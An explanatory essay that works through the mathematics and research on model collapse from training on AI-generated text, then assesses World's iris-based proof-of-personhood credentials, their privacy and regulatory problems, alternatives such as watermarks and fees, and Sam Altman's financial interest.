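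Each fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average. The reason is that a set of samples always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so measuring the spread around the sample's mean understates it. For a normal distribution, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each time, which gives

expected variance after k rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, one round costs only 1%. After 100 rounds, 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the variance remains.

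A typical run loses even more variance than the average, because a few runs in which the variance grew pull the average up. The median variance after 100 rounds is only about 13% of the original. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do, keeps the average variance constant, but the median still falls to about 36%. Random errors build up when each curve is fitted only to samples from the previous curve.

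Larger samples slow this down greatly. With n = 10,000, about 99% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, and language models train on trillions of words. But rare subjects are more vulnerable. If one page in a million discusses a certain beetle, a random sample of a million pages has a 37% chance of containing no page about it. A model trained on that sample gets no information about the beetle, and neither do later models trained only on its output. Collapse therefore affects unusual material first, while common material still looks fine.

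Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They proved that the bell curve eventually collapses, then tried the same procedure on a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

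News coverage focused on the jackrabbits, but the researchers also ran a version in which each generation's training data included 10% of the original human text. In that version, the models' performance declined only slightly.

### Keeping the old data

Developers don't throw away all their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. For linear regression (fitting a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions), they proved that the error grows without limit if the data is replaced but stays below a fixed ceiling if it accumulates. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved the same way, as did models that generated images and molecules.

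The bell curve example shows why. Each round again draws 100 new samples, but now adds them to the earlier data and fits the next curve to everything. In round t, the newest samples make up only 1/t of the data, and the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(n × t²), where n is the 100 samples drawn each round. The loss is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and about 0.11% in the third. After 100 rounds, only 1% of the data is original, but about 98% of the variance remains, and it would hardly fall any further after a million rounds.

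The web partly accumulates text and partly replaces it. Some old pages disappear and owners rewrite others with ChatGPT, but developers can still use Common Crawl snapshots from before good language models existed, and people keep writing. Suppose that 24 of every 100 samples come from the latest fitted curve and 76 are drawn fresh from the original one, which roughly matches the AI share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for web pages. The expected variance then levels off at about 99% of its original value.

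Keeping the old data when adding AI-generated data may prevent collapse, but no company can afford to train on a dataset that grows forever. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the dataset grow but trained each generation of models on a sample of fixed size. Performance got worse, but slowly, without the rapid breakdown that occurred when new data replaced the old.

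Another objection is that the bell curve's errors come only from random sampling, whereas a language model also makes systematic mistakes. If a model always gives the wrong year for a battle, a million more of its pages about the battle will repeat the mistake. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a type of regression, accuracy can stop improving as the training set grows if even 1% of the data is synthetic.

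This doesn't contradict the result about accumulation, although both papers use the word "collapse", because a model that stops improving is different from one that deteriorates with every generation. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that real developers don't create, such as deleting all the human data. That seems right, but the kind of collapse Dohmatob and colleagues describe doesn't require such conditions, and it deserves more attention than it gets.

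### Synthetic data that developers want

AI companies now produce large amounts of synthetic training data on purpose, which suggests that not all of it is harmful. Its effect depends on how developers select it. A developer can ask a model for 50 solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and keep the ones that work. The tests add information that the model didn't have, so the remaining data can be better than the model's average output.

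In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Strong Model Collapse*, found that discarding wrong answers, or choosing the best of several, could prevent collapse in tasks that included calculating with matrices and summarising news. This remedy works best for mathematics and code, because a calculation is much easier to check than an essay.

People filter out some of the bad AI-generated text before it reaches the web. Someone who publishes text from ChatGPT has often read it, thrown out a worse version or corrected a mistake. But whoever runs the network of advertising sites with the invented egg expert presumably checks nothing.

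The evidence on ordinary prose is mixed. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different blends of human and synthetic text. On large datasets, training reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster when a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model than when the models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model were less useful, and blends containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. The experiment covered only one generation of training, so it can't reveal damage that builds up over several.

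Developers can also try to remove AI text, or give it less weight. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used an AI detector to favour text that was probably human, and this prevented collapse in small models. The detector doesn't have to be right about every page, because a training set of billions of pages can easily lose some human-written ones.

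### Have the leading models suffered?

The most direct way to test whether AI text harms later models is to train otherwise identical models on web text from different years. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained small models on individual Common Crawl snapshots. Phrases typical of ChatGPT became more common in the snapshots after its release, but models trained on those snapshots did no worse on standard benchmarks. However, the latest snapshots dated from early 2024, when, going by Visokay and colleagues' growth rates, less than a tenth of pages contained AI text. Researchers should repeat the test with snapshots from 2026.

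The leading models show no visible collapse. They have improved rapidly as AI text has spread across the web, and are now far better at mathematics, programming and long tasks than the models of 2022. That rules out the popular prediction that models would soon deteriorate from training on AI output. AI text could still have done some harm that was offset by developers' much higher spending on computing power, data selection and later stages of training. Models might have improved slightly faster on a web with less AI text, but only the companies could test this at full scale.

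Tests of mathematics and code are also poor at detecting the first symptom of model collapse, a loss of variety, because a proof can be correct even if every model would write the same one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. This looks like an effect of model collapse, but it has other likely causes. Developers train their models on much the same data and then adjust them towards answers that people rate highly, which favours safe choices.

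If AI damages its own sources, it is more likely to do so by causing a shortage of new facts than a loss of variety. Developers can protect a model's command of language with text from 2021 or with synthetic text they have checked, but neither covers last night's council meeting. That information is available to a model only if someone attended and wrote it down, which depends largely on whether publishers can still pay people to do so.

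## Would proving that users are human help, and does Altman gain from it?

Proof of personhood is any way for users to show that they are unique humans without necessarily revealing who they are. It would make it harder for one operator to run thousands of fake accounts, but it can't show that a human wrote a particular post. Altman would presumably profit if websites adopted the eye-scan credential from World (formerly Worldcoin), the company he co-founded. His financial interest is a good reason to examine the remedy carefully, but it doesn't justify dismissing his remark about X.

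### From an eye to a credential

The company Tools for Humanity develops World's technology, including a spherical scanner called the Orb. According to World's *Frequently Asked Questions*, new users download an app and visit an Orb, which photographs their faces and irises, the coloured rings around the pupils. Tools for Humanity lists thermal, infrared and 3D sensors among the Orb's defences against fraud, such as someone holding up a picture of another person's eye.

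The Orb converts the iris images into an iris code. *The Orb's Eye*, by Annett, Keagle and Giordano, gives the code's length as 12,800 digits. Two photographs of one eye never produce exactly the same code, because the light and angle vary, so World looks for a close match. If it finds one, the person has enrolled before and can't have a second credential.

A database of everybody's iris codes would be a tempting target for thieves. World therefore splits each code into random-looking fragments and gives them to separate organisations. The number 7, for example, can be split into 12, −20 and 15, which add up to 7 but don't reveal it individually. The organisations can check a new code against the old ones by calculating with the fragments, without putting any code back together. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the operators in June 2025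 as Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and three universities in Germany, South Korea and California. World said the system could make 50 million comparisons a second.

The check has to be extremely accurate, and it gets harder as more people enrol. If f is the chance that two different people's codes match by accident, and N people have enrolled, then

chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer = 1 − (1 − f)^N

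If the chance that two different people's irises match by accident is one in a billion, World would wrongly reject about 1.8% of newcomers with 18 million people enrolled, but 63% with a billion enrolled. If the chance is one in a trillion, it would wrongly reject only about 0.1% even with a billion enrolled. World says it chose irises partly because they contain more random detail than faces or fingerprints, which makes accidental matches rarer.

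After the check, the Orb sends the encrypted images to the user's phone and deletes its own copies. The credential depends on a secret key that the app created on the phone. A public list of verified users contains an entry derived from that key, but no names.

When a user signs up for a website, their phone sends the site a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. This proof shows that the user holds the secret key for one of the entries on the list, without revealing which one.

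The site also needs to notice if the same person signs up twice. In World's original design, the phone solves this by computing

site code = H(secret key, site name)

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same code on one site, so a second account would stand out, but gets an unrelated code on every other site. According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, nobody can tell that proofs on two different services came from the same person, as long as the secret key doesn't leak. Websites can still track people in ordinary ways, such as by their browser settings.

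The cryptography can't verify that the Orb scanned a real eye. WorldDAO describes the Orb as the only component that everybody has to trust. Each Orb signs its messages with its own key, so a thief who extracted that key could perhaps enrol people who don't exist. World has published much of the design and has ethical hackers test the device. Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023) describes the Orb more cautiously, as a device that "purports to contain tamper-resistant hardware".

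### Eighteen million people

More than 18 million people had verified themselves at an Orb by July 2026, out of more than 39 million who had joined World's network, according to an investor's statement carried by AAP (2026). More than half of the members had therefore never had their eyes scanned. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found a similar gap in April 2025, when World had 12.35 million verified users and about 26 million IDs.

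The 18 million people verified at the company's metal spheres make up about 0.2% of the world's population. In 2021, the company predicted that it would reach a billion people by 2023. It added about 5.6 million verified users in the year to April 2026, and at that rate it would take another 175 years to reach a billion. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) reports that Tools for Humanity began laying off staff in June 2026, and suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over biometric data or travel to a scanner.

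In April 2026, World announced partnerships with several well-known companies. Tinder would show a badge on verified users' profiles in some countries, including Japan and the United States. Docusign would let signers prove they were human, and Zoom would check that the person on a video call was the one expected. The sign-in company Okta was only planning a product. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World added tools for banks in October. None of the April partners runs a public forum like X or Reddit, so those deals don't address the accounts Altman had noticed.

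Having a World ID also doesn't always mean someone has had an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of verification: a selfie, a government document or an iris scan at an Orb. Each company chooses the level it requires. A selfie is much more convenient, but it is weak evidence of a unique human now that AI can generate faces and video, so it helps to know which check is behind a "verified human" badge.

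### What regulators objected to

Several authorities have restricted World because of how it collects and keeps biometric data. Kenya suspended its sign-ups in August 2023. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told it to stop scanning irises in May 2024. In December 2024, the Bavarian data protection authority, which supervises World in the European Union, ordered it to give users a proper way to delete their iris data. Brazil barred it from paying people for scans in January 2025. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data collected there. Biometric Update reported later that month that members of parliament wanted proof that World had complied.

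World says it follows EU privacy law, collects biometric data only with explicit consent, and keeps no personal data from the scans. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* described an early option that let the company store users' iris images, but World now says the images stay on the user's phone unless the user chooses to share them.

But the system has to keep some record of each eye to recognise a person who comes back for a second credential. World splits this record into fragments held by different organisations, and considers them anonymous because none reveals anything alone. That protects users if one organisation is hacked, but not if all of them work together or a court compels them to. Because people can't replace an iris the way they can a stolen password, this small risk could last a lifetime.

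The right to delete data also conflicts with the purpose of the system. If a spammer could delete their record, scan their eyes again and get a new secret key, they would receive a new code on every site and could return to forums that had banned them. World could make people wait before enrolling again, but a short wait wouldn't stop a patient spammer, and a long one would require World to keep a record of the person after they asked to be deleted.

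World has given its users cryptocurrency, and the people who operate Orbs can earn it by signing others up. This complicates consent, because someone short of money may agree to the scan much more for the free tokens than for the credential. They may then be willing to sell the credential.

### What a limit of one account per person would stop

World isn't the only possible issuer. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), written by people from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and elsewhere, sets out the general case for such credentials. It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody, including the issuer, be able to trace what the holder does with it. It doesn't require biometrics, so a government could, for example, offer a credential to everybody with a tax number and have no way of following its use.

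Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who counts as human. This weakens the limit, but keeps it finite. The largest number of accounts an operator could run on a site is

accounts = people × issuers × accounts per credential

where "people" means the number of people whose credentials the operator controls. The fox8 botnet had at least 1,140 accounts on Twitter. If Twitter had accepted five issuers and allowed three accounts per credential, the operator would have needed the credentials of 76 people. With one issuer and one account each, the operator would have needed 1,140.

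The limit would work best against spammers who depend on replacing lost accounts. If a ban applied to a spammer's credential, they would need another person's credential to come back. The limit could have helped Digg for the same reason. It might also reduce royalty fraud on services like Deezer, because each fake listener would need a credential.

Proving that users are human would do much less about the other problems associated with the dead internet theory. Jean Philanthrope, the AI-generated man on Instagram, needs only one account, and whoever runs it could easily verify themselves. LinkedIn users who post text from ChatGPT are real people. The Russian operation in Latin America employed local staff who could all have passed an iris scan. People can also publish a thousand machine-written articles about eggs on their own websites without a social media account.

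The limit also works only if a site requires a credential from everyone. If it is optional, bots can go without one, and users have to decide whether to ignore unverified accounts. Requiring one isn't realistic at present, at least with World alone. If X has around 400 million accounts and all 18 million Orb users had an X account, a strict rule would lock out over 95% of accounts.

Even an optional credential could become hard to refuse. Adler and colleagues warn that readers might discount what unverified people say, or that a hostile government might keep credentials from dissidents. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on these documents would exclude many of them at first. Readers on forums already accuse one another of being bots, and they would have another reason to accuse someone who lacked a credential.

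### Borrowed credentials and AI agents

Bots have long been able to get past CAPTCHAs by sending them to human workers, who solve each one for a fraction of a cent. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" for personhood credentials if sites don't limit how often each credential can be used. A person would verify an account and then hand it over to a bot.

Limits would make this more expensive. Suppose that renting a credential costs $20 and the site bans a typical bot after it has earned $5 from advertising. The operator loses $15 per account and gives up. If the bot instead runs a romance scam that brings in $500 on average, the operator makes $480 per account and rents as many credentials as possible. Proof of personhood should therefore deter cheap spam more than serious fraud or government influence campaigns, whose operators care less about the price. Most of the replies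 that annoy people on X are probably cheap spam, so this would still be an improvement.

World has a partial defence against lending. An app can ask for a face check, in which the phone compares its owner's face with the pictures taken at the Orb. This stops a thief from using a stolen phone, but a willing lender can look into the camera once and then hand over the account. Daily checks would be more tiresome for lenders and ordinary users alike.

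Many users will have their own AI agents, so a bot could post from a verified account without the owner selling it to a bot operator. Someone might verify themselves on a forum and then tell an agent to post there every morning in their style. A machine would write everything on the account, even though it has one real owner who has broken no limit. A badge labeled "human" could then mislead readers more than having no badge at all.

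Adler and colleagues recognise this problem, and give the example of somebody who passes a dating site's check and then lets an agent run a romance scam from the account. They reply that one such account does much less damage than hundreds, which is true but doesn't help the person being scammed. They also suggest that sites which forbid agents look for other signs, such as an account that is active at all hours. Those sites would then be guessing from behaviour again, with the same difficulties that detectors have in recognising agents.

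World connects agents to people instead of blocking the agents. It has worked with the software company Vercel on a tool that pauses an automated process until a verified human approves the next step. Okta's planned product would let a site limit the total traffic from one person's agents. These are sensible ways to control agents that buy tickets or sign contracts, because the site's operator mostly needs to know who is responsible. They don't help a reader find out whether anybody thought about a reply, because a person could approve 200 drafts in ten minutes without reading any of them.

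### Cheaper and less intrusive alternatives

Government identity checks are the most obvious alternative. They connect an account to a legal person, which makes fraudsters easier to prosecute, but they give the site far more information than it needs. A woman who posts about an abusive husband may be willing to prove she is human but not to upload her passport. Remote checks are also becoming less reliable, because AI can produce a convincing selfie of somebody holding a driving licence. A credential that a government issues once, and that sites can verify without learning the holder's name, would avoid most of these problems. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's existing Person Credential as a relevant example.

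Sites can charge for accounts instead of scanning users. At $8 a month each, a thousand accounts cost $96,000 a year, which is too much for most spammers. Elon Musk gave the cost to bot operators as one reason for introducing paid subscriptions on Twitter. But a successful fraudster can easily afford $8 a month, which is a serious expense for many honest users, particularly in poorer countries. Charging also doesn't stop a person from paying for several accounts.

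Forums can also rely on members to vouch for one another. A newcomer needs an invitation, and if they turn out to be a spammer, the moderators can expel whoever invited them. Fake accounts can invite one another endlessly, but only a few invitations connect them to real members, so moderators can remove the whole group at once. This works well for a small forum or a group chat, but it would work badly for a site like X, where people are supposed to be able to join without knowing anybody.

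All of these methods concern accounts. The other approach is to mark the content, which at least addresses the question of who wrote it.

A watermark for text is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common method, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before choosing each word, and slightly favours the green ones. Ordinary writing is about half green. A person with the key counts the green words, g, among all n words and calculates

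z = (g − n/2) ÷ (√n / 2)

which measures how far the count is from what chance would produce. If 130 words in a 200-word text are green, z is about 4.2, and human writing would reach that less than once in 50,000 texts. If 13 words in a 20-word comment are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.3. About one human comment in eight would do as well. Watermarks are thus least useful for short posts like the ones Altman was talking about.

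A bot operator can also remove a watermark by having another model reword the text. Operators who run an open model on their own computers can sometimes delete the watermarking code. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. A strong watermark is good evidence of AI use, and would catch careless operators like the one behind fox8.

Provenance records attach a signed history to a file, showing, for example, which camera took a picture or which program generated it. They are better suited to images and video than to short comments. A newspaper could use them to prove that its photograph is genuine, but a screenshot of an AI image is a new file without the record. Visible labels can disappear in the same way, as happened when somebody reposted the AI-generated explosion on TikTok.

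Marking content also can't reveal a fake crowd. Adler and colleagues describe large numbers of bots that only repost what real people wrote, which makes the posts look more popular than they are. Watermarks and personhood credentials therefore complement each other, since watermarks can help show where a text came from, and credentials can help show how many people are behind a set of accounts.

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this marking compulsory, with 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. An amendment adopted in 2026 gave systems already on the market a few extra months to meet this marking requirement. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose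 it. The same applies to AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

The exception for reviewed text is reasonable, because a newspaper that checks an article is responsible for it whether or not AI wrote it. But the exception also means readers can't assume that unlabeled text was written by a person. Fraudsters and foreign intelligence services will ignore the rules. The rules could still help if the largest AI companies mark their output and platforms check for the marks, since many operators use whichever model is most convenient.

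### Altman's two companies

World's publicity depends on the difficulty of telling people from AI, which Altman's other company, OpenAI, makes worse by selling products that generate content. World says that Altman, Max Novendstern and Alex Blania conceived the project. In April 2026, Altman opened the launch of its new version with an argument for telling people from AI, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. He told the audience to expect "more stuff generated by AI than by humans", UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* reports.

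Altman's argument doesn't match the product very well. If machines write more than people do, readers may want to know which texts a person wrote, and a World ID can't show that. Advertising it as a limit on how many accounts one person can run would be more accurate but less exciting.

The two companies may also become more closely connected. In January 2026, Forbes reported that OpenAI was working on a humans-only social network and might use World's Orb to keep out bots. The Block's *OpenAI social network could tap World's eyeball-scanning Orbs* (2026) notes that the report relied on anonymous sources, and The News' reprint, *OpenAI wants to create biometric social network to kill X’s bot problem* (2026), says the network was still at a very early stage. The report is therefore evidence that OpenAI was considering the idea, but not that it had decided to go ahead.

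Even so, World's cryptocurrency surged after the report, according to a Biometric Update headline. Investors evidently thought OpenAI could make World more valuable by adopting its credential. If OpenAI does launch such a network, its board should have someone other than Altman choose the verification method.

World hasn't obviously prospered since Altman's remark about X, given its slow growth and the layoffs. OpenAI has joined the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for passwordless sign-in, to work on standards for identifying AI agents, so its identity work doesn't rely on World alone.

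Altman's financial interest in a remedy doesn't make his warning false, but it could lead him to exaggerate. The closest thing to an independent source on LLM-run accounts is X, which removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. Musk controls X and competes with OpenAI, so he has no reason to invent bots for the benefit of Altman's other company.

Altman's interest matters more in the choice of remedy. Someone can agree with him about the bots and still prefer a government credential, a small fee or an invitation-only forum to an iris scan. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) objects that World praises decentralisation while putting itself at the centre of an app it is building for people to chat, play games, manage money and receive their pay. World replies that anyone can use its open-source protocol. But World benefits when people choose its credential, so it is a poor judge of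 whether they need one. Even *Personhood credentials*, which three people at OpenAI helped write, takes no position on which design is best.

OpenAI can't fix the problem alone. If it had somehow stopped its models from writing social media posts in September 2025, most bot operators could have switched within a day to a model from Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or one of several Chinese companies.

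That defends OpenAI against the claim that it caused the whole problem, but it is a weaker defence of what OpenAI does with its own products. In 2024, the company said it had developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but was still considering whether to use it, partly because determined users could remove it and it might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Both concerns are legitimate. A watermark could also drive customers to competitors that don't have one, whereas a World ID leaves the work to the public. OpenAI could also publish regular estimates of how many of its customers automate social media accounts. These would provide more evidence about Altman's claim than his post did, and nobody would need an eye scan.
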